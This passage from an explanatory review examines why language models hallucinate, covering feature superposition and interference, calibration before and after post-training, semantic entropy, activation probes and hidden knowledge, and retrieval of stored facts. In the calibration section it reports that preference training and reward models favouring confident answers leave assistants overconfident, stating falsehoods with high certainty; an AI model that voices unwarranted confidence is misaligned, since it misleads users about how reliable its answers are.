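| None | 53.8 | 41.8 | 47.6 | 96.2 | 55.1 | 30.6 |
| All-shared (9–10%) | 16.7 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Partial-shared (10–13%) | 52.9 | 40.4 | 49.2 | 90.2 | 51.7 | 25.4 |
| Random (15%) | 53.1 | 41.8 | 47.3 | 94.8 | 47.1 | 0.8 |

Removing the all-shared neurons severely damaged performance, the opposite of what should happen if they contributed mostly noise. Random neurons are a weak comparison because about three quarters of all neurons were inactive in every language. Partial-shared neurons are a better comparison, and removing a similar number of them did little harm. On the altered-fact task in Russian, however, removing random neurons did at least as much damage as removing the all-shared ones.

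The accuracy figures don't measure hallucination. Random guessing on the inference task would be right about a third of the time, so a score of 3.5% suggests the damaged model had mostly stopped giving any of the three permitted answers. Switching off a neuron removes its useful signal along with any leak. A neuron could be essential to correct answers and still cause an occasional false one.

The all-shared neurons may not be polysemantic, since a neuron that represents Italy or a request for a yes-or-no answer should be active for every translation of the same question. Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron stayed in the same group for all examples in a task, so the groups describe how neurons respond to a given question rather than fixed types of neuron. In the upper layers, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French, which would be surprising if sharing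 depended mainly on similar vocabulary. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) found that overlapping neurons had more similar activation patterns than random ones, both within and across language families, and interpreted this as a sign of shared meaning.

Sharing between languages can still cause errors. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that transfer from a model's first language can both help and harm its grammar in another. When English was the target language, a more dominant first language increased harmful transfer but had no significant effect on helpful transfer. Such errors are systematic because they come from applying one language's patterns to another.

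### Interference that recurs across models

The strongest evidence against purely random interference comes from *Signal in the Noise*, which Gong and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, they used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features that have unrelated meanings but interfere with each other. Some patterns of interference appeared in both models. Effects based on these patterns carried over to much larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and changed their output in predictable ways.

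This is compatible with the unrelated accidental connections in Olah and colleagues' toy networks if real models share only part of their interference. Gong and colleagues selected patterns that the two small models shared, so the transfer doesn't show what proportion of interference is stable. They also measured changes in next-token probabilities, which don't necessarily turn a true answer into a false one.

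The finding weakens one way of telling the accounts apart, which is to check whether independently trained models make the same mistakes. If some interference recurs across models, they could share a mistake because their features overlap in the same way, so a shared mistake is weaker evidence for another cause.

The structure of the training text could explain why patterns recur. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied features that occur independently, but features in real text are often correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a small network trained on correlated features can arrange them so that interference strengthens the right signal. Suppose fashion comes up in 30% of passages about Milan. If the directions for Milan and fashion overlap by 0.3, mentioning the city produces a reading of 0.3 for fashion, which is the best estimate from the city's name alone.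 That reading is misleading in a passage about Milan's football clubs.

Networks trained on similar text should learn similar overlaps of this kind. The directions in the small networks formed circular arrangements and clusters of related meanings, both of which also appear in real language models. Features that a person would consider unrelated might also be statistically connected in the text, though the transfer between models does not establish this.

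### Side effects that follow meaning

Researchers can measure overlap more directly by steering, which means pushing a model's internal vectors along a chosen direction. If directions overlap at random, steering one feature should affect others unpredictably. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) found that these side effects are largely predictable, though earlier researchers had generally treated them as random.

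The researchers studied 28 scales of meaning, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, in Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's input vector from the other's, and averaged the results to get a direction. They then shifted a word's vector by 35% of its length along one direction and asked the model which of two opposites on a different scale fitted the word better. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind".

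The side effect grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two directions. A shift of 0.35 along one direction moves the word by about 0.1 along another if their cosine is 0.3, but by only about 0.01 if their cosine is 0.03, the typical value for random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Many pairs of scales had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The most closely aligned pairs produced side effects of about 10 percentage points in the smallest model, and weaker but still clear effects in the two larger models. The researchers saw similar, somewhat weaker patterns in Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters.

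The overlaps resembled the associations that people make. Across pairs of scales, the cosines correlated at 0.76 with the corresponding relationships in a survey of 1,750 people. Reducing the overlap with an existing method made the model's placement of words on the scales match human ratings about 20% less well. The model therefore uses at least some of the overlap as information, and removing all of it could make the model worse.

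The overlap can still do harm. A model that infers kindness from beauty will be wrong about a beautiful but cruel person. Such an error is more like a stereotype than random noise, because it would recur whenever the same association misled the model. But Kozlowski and colleagues asked about associations that have no correct answer, and they changed only the vectors at the model's input. They did not test whether semantic overlap leads to false statements of fact.

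### Training on arithmetic and facts together

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) give a simple case where combining two tasks ruined performance. They trained small transformers from scratch to add and subtract single digits, to recite the capitals of 50 places, or to do both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with addition listed before subtraction.

| Approximate size | Arithmetic alone | Arithmetic, trained with facts | Facts alone | Facts, trained with arithmetic |
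|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 parameters | 100 / 100 | 31 / 39 | 8 | 2 |
| 6,000 parameters | 98 / 98 | 95 / 97 | 100 | 88 |
| 22,000 parameters | 98 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 10.6 million parameters | 98 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 100 | 100 |

The smallest network learned neither arithmetic nor the capitals when trained on both. It had also failed to learn the capitals on their own, so only its failure at arithmetic can be blamed on the combination. The damage was slight at 6,000 parameters and gone at 22,000, which suggests a shortage of capacity more than harm from sharing itself. The combined training also used longer stretches of text and smaller batches than training on arithmetic alone, which may have contributed.

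Barron and White also withheld all sums that combine 5 and 7. The smallest network solved them after training on arithmetic alone, but not after training on arithmetic and facts together. The larger networks never solved them either way, although they had learned every other sum. The larger networks therefore failed because they memorised the examples instead of learning the rule, not because facts were added to their training.

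Barron and White conjecture that hallucination may partly stem from trying to store too many facts in one model, which could impair its ability to generalise. A network that gives wrong sums because it has not learned to add fails differently from one that has stored the right fact but retrieves a wrong one. Current models also have millions of times as many parameters as the networks in which the two tasks interfered.

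### Superposition and adversarial errors

The link between superposition and adversarial examples now has stronger support than when Elhage and colleagues proposed it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 toy networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they increased superposition by making the features rarer, the networks generally became more vulnerable to small input changes chosen to cause errors.

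Vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, as in h = x₁ − x₂, so it depends on how features overlap as well as how many there are. Making features rarer also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the networks with more superposition look less vulnerable, so the true effect may be larger.

They also tested the reverse direction by training toy networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. This made the networks harder to fool and reduced superposition for equally rare features. In one comparison, a network without this training had about twice as much interference between features as one with it.

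In a real network, the researchers could manipulate only robustness, so they compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had been through different amounts of training on attacked images. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as a substitute. The activations of the more robust versions were easier to reconstruct, which is consistent with less superposition, but other changes in the activations might have the same effect. In the network's last stage, a strong attack increased the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a weaker one hardly changed it.

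Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they can't say how much it contributes in real networks. Their evidence bears less directly on hallucination, because their experiments involved deliberate attacks and no language model.

### Whether interference shrinks as models grow

Under the interference account, wider networks should lose less to interference because they have more room for their features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives this prediction from the geometry of overlapping vectors. If a network packs many more features than dimensions into a space of width m and spreads them out evenly, the average squared overlap between two features is about 1/m. The squared error from a leak is proportional to this squared overlap, so doubling the width should halve the loss that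 interference causes.

Liu and colleagues tested this in toy networks with up to 10,240 features. They controlled superposition through weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, and used a reversed form of it to push each feature's vector towards a length of 1. Networks with strong superposition followed the 1/m rule for several distributions of feature frequency. They also had a lower loss than networks of the same width with weak superposition, which represented only the common features, without overlap.

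To compare this with real language models, they examined four open families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlap between the output vectors with which the model scores tokens. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, and the following formula fitted the loss well:

loss = C / m^0.91 + remainder

The remainder does not depend on width and includes the unpredictability of language. The exponent has an uncertainty of 0.04 and is close to the predicted value of 1.

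This agreement does not prove that interference causes the loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the measurements concern the output layer and don't identify the mechanism in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues also cite a different theory that predicts the same 1/m rule. In that theory, many parameters do the same job and their errors average out, but it mainly applies to networks with more parameters than they need.

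If interference follows this rule, it should be much weaker in larger models. Liu and colleagues infer from an earlier set of models that the number of parameters grows roughly as m^2.52. Going from 100 million to 70 billion parameters therefore makes a model about 13 times as wide and reduces the typical overlap by a factor of nearly 4. If both models stored the same facts, the larger one should make far fewer errors from interference, as the wider matrix store did.

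But larger models also store more facts. The noise in the matrix store depends on the number of facts divided by the width, so a store twice as wide with twice as many facts is wrong just as often. If the number of facts grew as fast as the number of parameters, the noise would increase. Real networks use better storage schemes, but smaller overlaps still don't guarantee fewer false answers.

The available results only partly fit the prediction. Li found that accuracy on obscure facts keeps rising with size in models far above 70 billion parameters, but Liu and colleagues note that models beyond that size seem to have grown mainly in depth. Smaller overlaps can't easily explain improvements that come without much extra width.

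How often a model gives false answers also depends on how often it declines to answer. The very small MiniCPM5-1B has a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.5 on *AA-Omniscience*, which interference alone would not predict. A fairer test would use only questions whose answers each model has been shown to store but may fail to recall, as in the study by Calderon and colleagues. If interference causes these recall failures, they should become rarer as models in the same family get wider.

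### Changing superposition in a language model

No published experiment appears to have changed the amount of superposition in a language model while holding its knowledge fixed, and then measured hallucination. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that they had no method for controlling superposition in real models. The nearest attempt is *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), which works towards making features in language models almost orthogonal. The goal is to let researchers change one feature without disturbing others, not to reduce false answers.

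Based on the toy experiments, researchers could pretrain several language models on the same text with different amounts of weight decay, then check whether the overlap between token vectors differs from model to model. Liu and colleagues suspect that some existing designs already increase superposition, such as nGPT, which keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length. They also note that models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition may differ in other abilities, such as reasoning.

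Keeping knowledge fixed would be harder. Toy networks with weak superposition did not represent rare features at all. A language model with less superposition might therefore confuse fewer facts but also store fewer, which could make it guess more often. Comparing total false answers would not separate these two effects.

Researchers could solve this by using only facts that every version can supply when it sees the beginning of the relevant passage, as in the test by Calderon and colleagues. They would then ask for those facts without the passage and count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately. All versions would need the same post-training, since a difference in how readily they decline to answer could hide or imitate an effect of superposition. If the versions with less superposition still gave fewer false answers, interference would be the most likely reason.

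## Whether the model registers that it is guessing

When a model names the wrong country for a village, it may have no internal sign that the answer is doubtful, or it may have one that doesn't show in the text. The four accounts lead to different expectations about which is the case.

If models guess because training rewards guessing, their uncertainty should still be detectable in the base model's probabilities or the assistant's activations. A faulty decision to answer would also leave uncertainty unused, because a familiar name can suppress the model's tendency to decline even when it has no well-supported answer to the particular question.

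With either interference or limited memory, a model's confidence may or may not show that it is guessing. In the matrix store, wrong answers tend to have lower scores when interference is light, but heavy interference removes this sign of doubt. A model that lacks a fact can also show doubt by spreading its probability over many answers. But in Guo and Li's theorem, the best use of limited memory gives some falsehoods exactly the same confidence as facts, so the model's confidence could not reveal them.

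### Calibration before and after post-training

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 for the finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training makes their calibration worse even when their accuracy improves. Calibration also differs between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its choice a probability of about 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

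In a multiple-choice test, a single token such as "B" is the whole answer, so its probability is the model's confidence. Confidence is harder to measure on an open question because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples 50 answers to each question, groups them by meaning, and uses the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

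More than 650 evaluations covered trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, using models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining should have this effect. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of its most common answer would reduce the training loss, so training should already have made that change if it is easy to learn. The change requires the model to predict, before it writes the first token, how its own answers will be distributed. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but less so for a long calculation. Consistent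 with the theory, base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned before answering. Their most common answer to a school problem was almost always right, but it made up far less than 100% of the samples.

In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Fine-tuning on example answers can therefore teach a model to name a country every time while its uncertainty still shows in how much the countries it names vary. Preference training seems to reduce that variation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a possible reason from Leng and colleagues, who found that the models used to score answers in reinforcement learning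 often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

These results support the incentive account, since the uncertainty is present before post-training and less visible afterwards. However, a well-calibrated model's confidence may not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, since it may be equally confident in all of them.

### Measuring the spread of answers

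Semantic entropy uses the same grouping to detect individual errors. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues applied it to hallucination in *Nature* in 2024. The researcher samples several answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

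H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, with the sum running over all groups

Suppose a model answers "In which country is Milan?" ten times in ten different wordings, all of which mean Italy. These answers form one group, so the entropy is 0. If the method counted each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. For an obscure village, the model might answer Romania four times, Bulgaria three times, Serbia twice and Greece once. The entropy would be 1.28, which suggests that the model is guessing.

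If the model says Romania ten times and the village is in Bulgaria, the entropy is 0 again, so entropy does not separate this error from the correct answer about Milan. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. They then tested several detection methods separately on two equal-sized sets of errors, one self-consistent and the other varying between samples.

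The table shows the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions, one on trivia and one on science. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The second method uses the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. The probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations and tested here on the same kind of questions it was trained on.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
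|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy is good at detecting errors that vary from sample to sample, but no better than chance at detecting errors the model repeats. This follows almost directly from its definition, because repeated errors hardly vary across samples, while some correct answers vary a little. The check that Kalai and colleagues ran on four leading models, which compares two sampled answers, has the same limit.

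A model can repeat an error in every sample even when it gives the right answer some probability. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the differences between token scores before the softmax. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 90% and the right one 10%, and each is a single token, this temperature raises the wrong answer's probability to about 99%, and all 15 samples will be wrong about 83% of the time. At a temperature of 1, all 15 would be wrong only about 21% of the time. Some of the errors in the last column might therefore vary at a higher temperature.

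Rephrasing a question may also reveal doubt that repeated sampling misses, since an assistant can answer one wording very consistently and still give a different answer to another. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat model's answers depended more on the question's wording. Combining paraphrases did little to improve the base model's calibration, which was already good for individual phrasings.

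Tan and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. They suggest that repeated errors may come from misconceptions in the training text or from biases introduced by supervised training, but did not test either cause.

Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. A widespread misconception should affect both models, so this low figure suggests causes specific to one model, possibly including accidental overlap between its stored facts. But Llama is five times as large and had different training data, so it may simply have known many of the answers.

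### Reading doubt from the activations

The best evidence of unexpressed doubt in these experiments is that the probe could often distinguish wrong answers from right ones even when all the sampled answers to a question agreed. However, the right and wrong answers were to different questions. Models are more often wrong about obscure subjects, so a probe that detected obscurity would score well without detecting anything about the answer itself.

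The probe also worked less well on unfamiliar material. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its AUROC on repeated errors was between 0.69 and 0.79, so part of the signal seems specific to the kind of question. They also ran the answers through a second model and trained another probe on that model's activations. When training and test questions came from the same set, using both probes raised AUROC on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. This is useful for catching errors, but it is little evidence of what the first model registers, because the second probe may be relying on the second model's knowledge of the answer.

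A probe can detect a model's uncertainty even when the model does not represent the right answer. For example, the model might represent "Romania" as a poor answer without representing a better one. To test whether it represents the right answer, researchers need to compare possible answers to the same question.

### Facts known but not stated

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made that comparison. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a given method of scoring ranks its possible answers:

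K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

A model has hidden knowledge if K is higher for a score based on its internal activations than for any score based on its output probabilities. The researchers compared a linear probe of the activations with three output-based scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability the model assigned to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

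The researchers asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not appeared. One question was about the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows some of the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

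| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| BMW | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", and when asked whether that answer was true, it gave a probability of 94%. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. Simhi and colleagues have studied such errors, which a model makes with high certainty despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. Missing information cannot explain these errors, and they are a problem for any method that relies on the model's stated or implied confidence. The B58 case fits interference well because two subjects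 share a name and the more strongly associated one determines the answer. But it is a single example, and Gekhman and colleagues did not test how often overlap causes such errors.

Across all questions, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best outside score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. The best outside score was always the probability of "True", so Llama's small gap suggests that asking it directly can bring out much of what the probe detects.

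On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. Yet on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it. A flaw in the probe's training would not easily explain this. Its positive examples were the model's own most likely answers when these were correct, and its negative examples were wrong answers sampled at a high temperature. A probe that had learned from these only to recognise likely answers would have ranked an answer the model never gave near the bottom.

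Most errors still did not involve complete hidden knowledge. The models' most likely answers were right 21% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 24%, and adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32%. On roughly two thirds of the questions, the probe scored a wrong answer highest even when the correct one was among the candidates. A better probe might pick the correct answer more often, but the models may lack much of the information about these obscure facts.

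### Stored facts that the model fails to retrieve

Calderon and colleagues' test with Wikipedia passages separates storage from retrieval without looking at activations. For rare facts, retrieval can lag far behind storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. But without reasoning first, it recalled 85% of the popular facts it had stored and only 63% of the rare ones.

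Larger size mainly helped models store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, a larger share of their errors came from failing to retrieve facts they had stored.

Recall also depended on the direction of the question. If a text says that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, "Where did Oasis first play?" follows the order of the text, and "Which famous band first played at the Boardwalk?" reverses it. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed the text and 74% when it reversed it. Reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models when they came with four answers to choose from. The models had evidently learned the link in both directions but could not always produce the answer without seeing the options.

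Interference may be one reason models recognise answers they can't recall, because a multiple-choice question removes most of the competing answers. In the matrix store with 20,000 facts and 100 possible answers, 60% were wrong. If only the correct answer and three others are allowed, the same noise causes an error about 13% of the time. Interference does not explain why reversed questions are harder to begin with, which is possibly because training mostly teaches a model to predict the second name from the first.

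### Why reasoning first can help

A model often recalls more facts if it writes out its reasoning before it answers, even when the question has no steps to work through. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, reasoning recovered at most 20% of the facts that the models had not stored, a much smaller share than for stored facts. The gains were largest where recall was weakest; for example, reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Reasoning also made correct answers more consistent, so the gains did not come only from a wider range of guesses.

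Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated how reasoning improves accuracy, mainly in Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They first replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 21% without reasoning to 26% on one set of questions, and from 46% to 55% on another. Writing the phrase only once raised accuracy less, so the extra computation itself must have helped. But on the first set, accuracy fell once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

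The content of the reasoning helped as well. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned, removed any that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the question with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of a similar length. For example, it got the tenth king of Nepal wrong when it answered directly but right when it was given a list of the first nine.

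This could work by making the question more specific. In an associative memory, related facts could move the question's key closer to the right answer's key and further from the keys of competing answers. The result therefore fits interference, although related facts could also help in any store whose contents depend on context.

The facts a model recalls while reasoning can be false. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 41% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were true and 26% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Much of this gap comes from harder questions, which produce more false facts and more wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question, the gap shrank but remained.

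*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this. Reasoning further only when it is worthwhile also requires a model to detect when its first answer is unreliable. The retrieval experiments measure whether reasoning helps, but not whether the model registers beforehand that it needs to reason.

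### Warning signs in the prompt

Some signs of a coming error appear before the model writes anything. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, asked Gemma 2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, to summarise 1,006 articles. Another model scored each summary from 0 (fully faithful to the article) to 1 (fully hallucinated). The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find which features were active while Gemma read each article, and fitted a linear model to predict the score from those features.

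Features from layer 11, in the middle of the network, worked best. They explained about 27% of the variation in the scores of articles not used to train the linear model, and predicted with 73% accuracy whether a score would be above or below the median. Features from the last layer tested had no predictive value.

The researchers then switched off the ten layer-11 features, out of 16,384, that mattered most to the prediction. For the worst quarter of the summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. In one case, the original summary of an article about care homes in Wales gave a completion date that was not in the article, and the new summary left it out.

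Part of the improvement may be regression to the mean. The researchers chose these 252 summaries for their high scores, so almost any intervention that produced new summaries would probably have lowered the average somewhat. The scores also reflect flaws other than invention, since another original summary scored badly partly because it offered only a vague moral about staying positive. The new average of 0.72 is still high, so the ten features are at most one contributor among several.

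A model writing a summary is given the source text, so this experiment does not show that the same features cause errors in facts recalled from memory. Suresh and colleagues also tested their prediction method on trivia. Features active on the question alone predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, about as good as the best of the comparison methods, which analyse generated answers. But a classifier that uses only the question may be detecting that the question is difficult.

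Their other experiments suggest a possible link to interference. When they shuffled the words of a text, the average number of active features in a small language model increased, by as much as 81 in one layer. In a network with superposition, more features active at once should mean more interference between them, but the researchers did not measure interference directly. Shuffled text is also unlike the sparse autoencoders' training text, so the autoencoders may have needed more features to describe the same activations.

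### From a pattern of errors to its cause

Different causes can produce the same pattern of errors, so the pattern alone does not identify the cause. It is reasonable to suspect random noise when a model's answers are scattered, and a systematic confusion between two subjects when it repeats the same error every time. If a probe finds doubt that the model does not express, it is also reasonable to suspect the model's incentives or its decision to answer.

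The weights are fixed after training, so interference can produce the same error every time. A stable error can come from accidental overlap, a false statement in the training text, or a regularity that doesn't apply to the case. Even without interference, a well-calibrated model should give scattered answers when asked about a birthday it has never seen.

Post-training can also change the pattern of a model's answers without changing what the model has stored. Suppose a base model gives three countries probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If post-training triples the differences between their scores, the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. The ranking is the same, but a researcher who samples a few answers would now see mostly the same wrong answer instead of scattered guesses. Comparisons between assistants with different post-training are therefore poor evidence about how their memories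 work.

Readable doubt also does not rule out interference, as the lightly loaded matrix store shows. Interference could produce both the wrong answer and the doubt, while the reward for guessing explains why the model answers anyway. But readable doubt is evidence against the idea that interference or a lack of memory has made all wrong answers indistinguishable from right ones.

A probe also doesn't show that the model itself uses the information. Researchers train the probe on answers they have already marked as right or wrong, and the model's later layers may not use the pattern it finds. H-Neurons, for example, help to predict false answers, but suppressing them has not reliably reduced errors. The recognition features in Gemma are stronger evidence that a model uses such information, because changing them altered how often the model declined to answer. But these features indicate only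 whether a name is familiar, and a model can recognize a name without having the particular fact.
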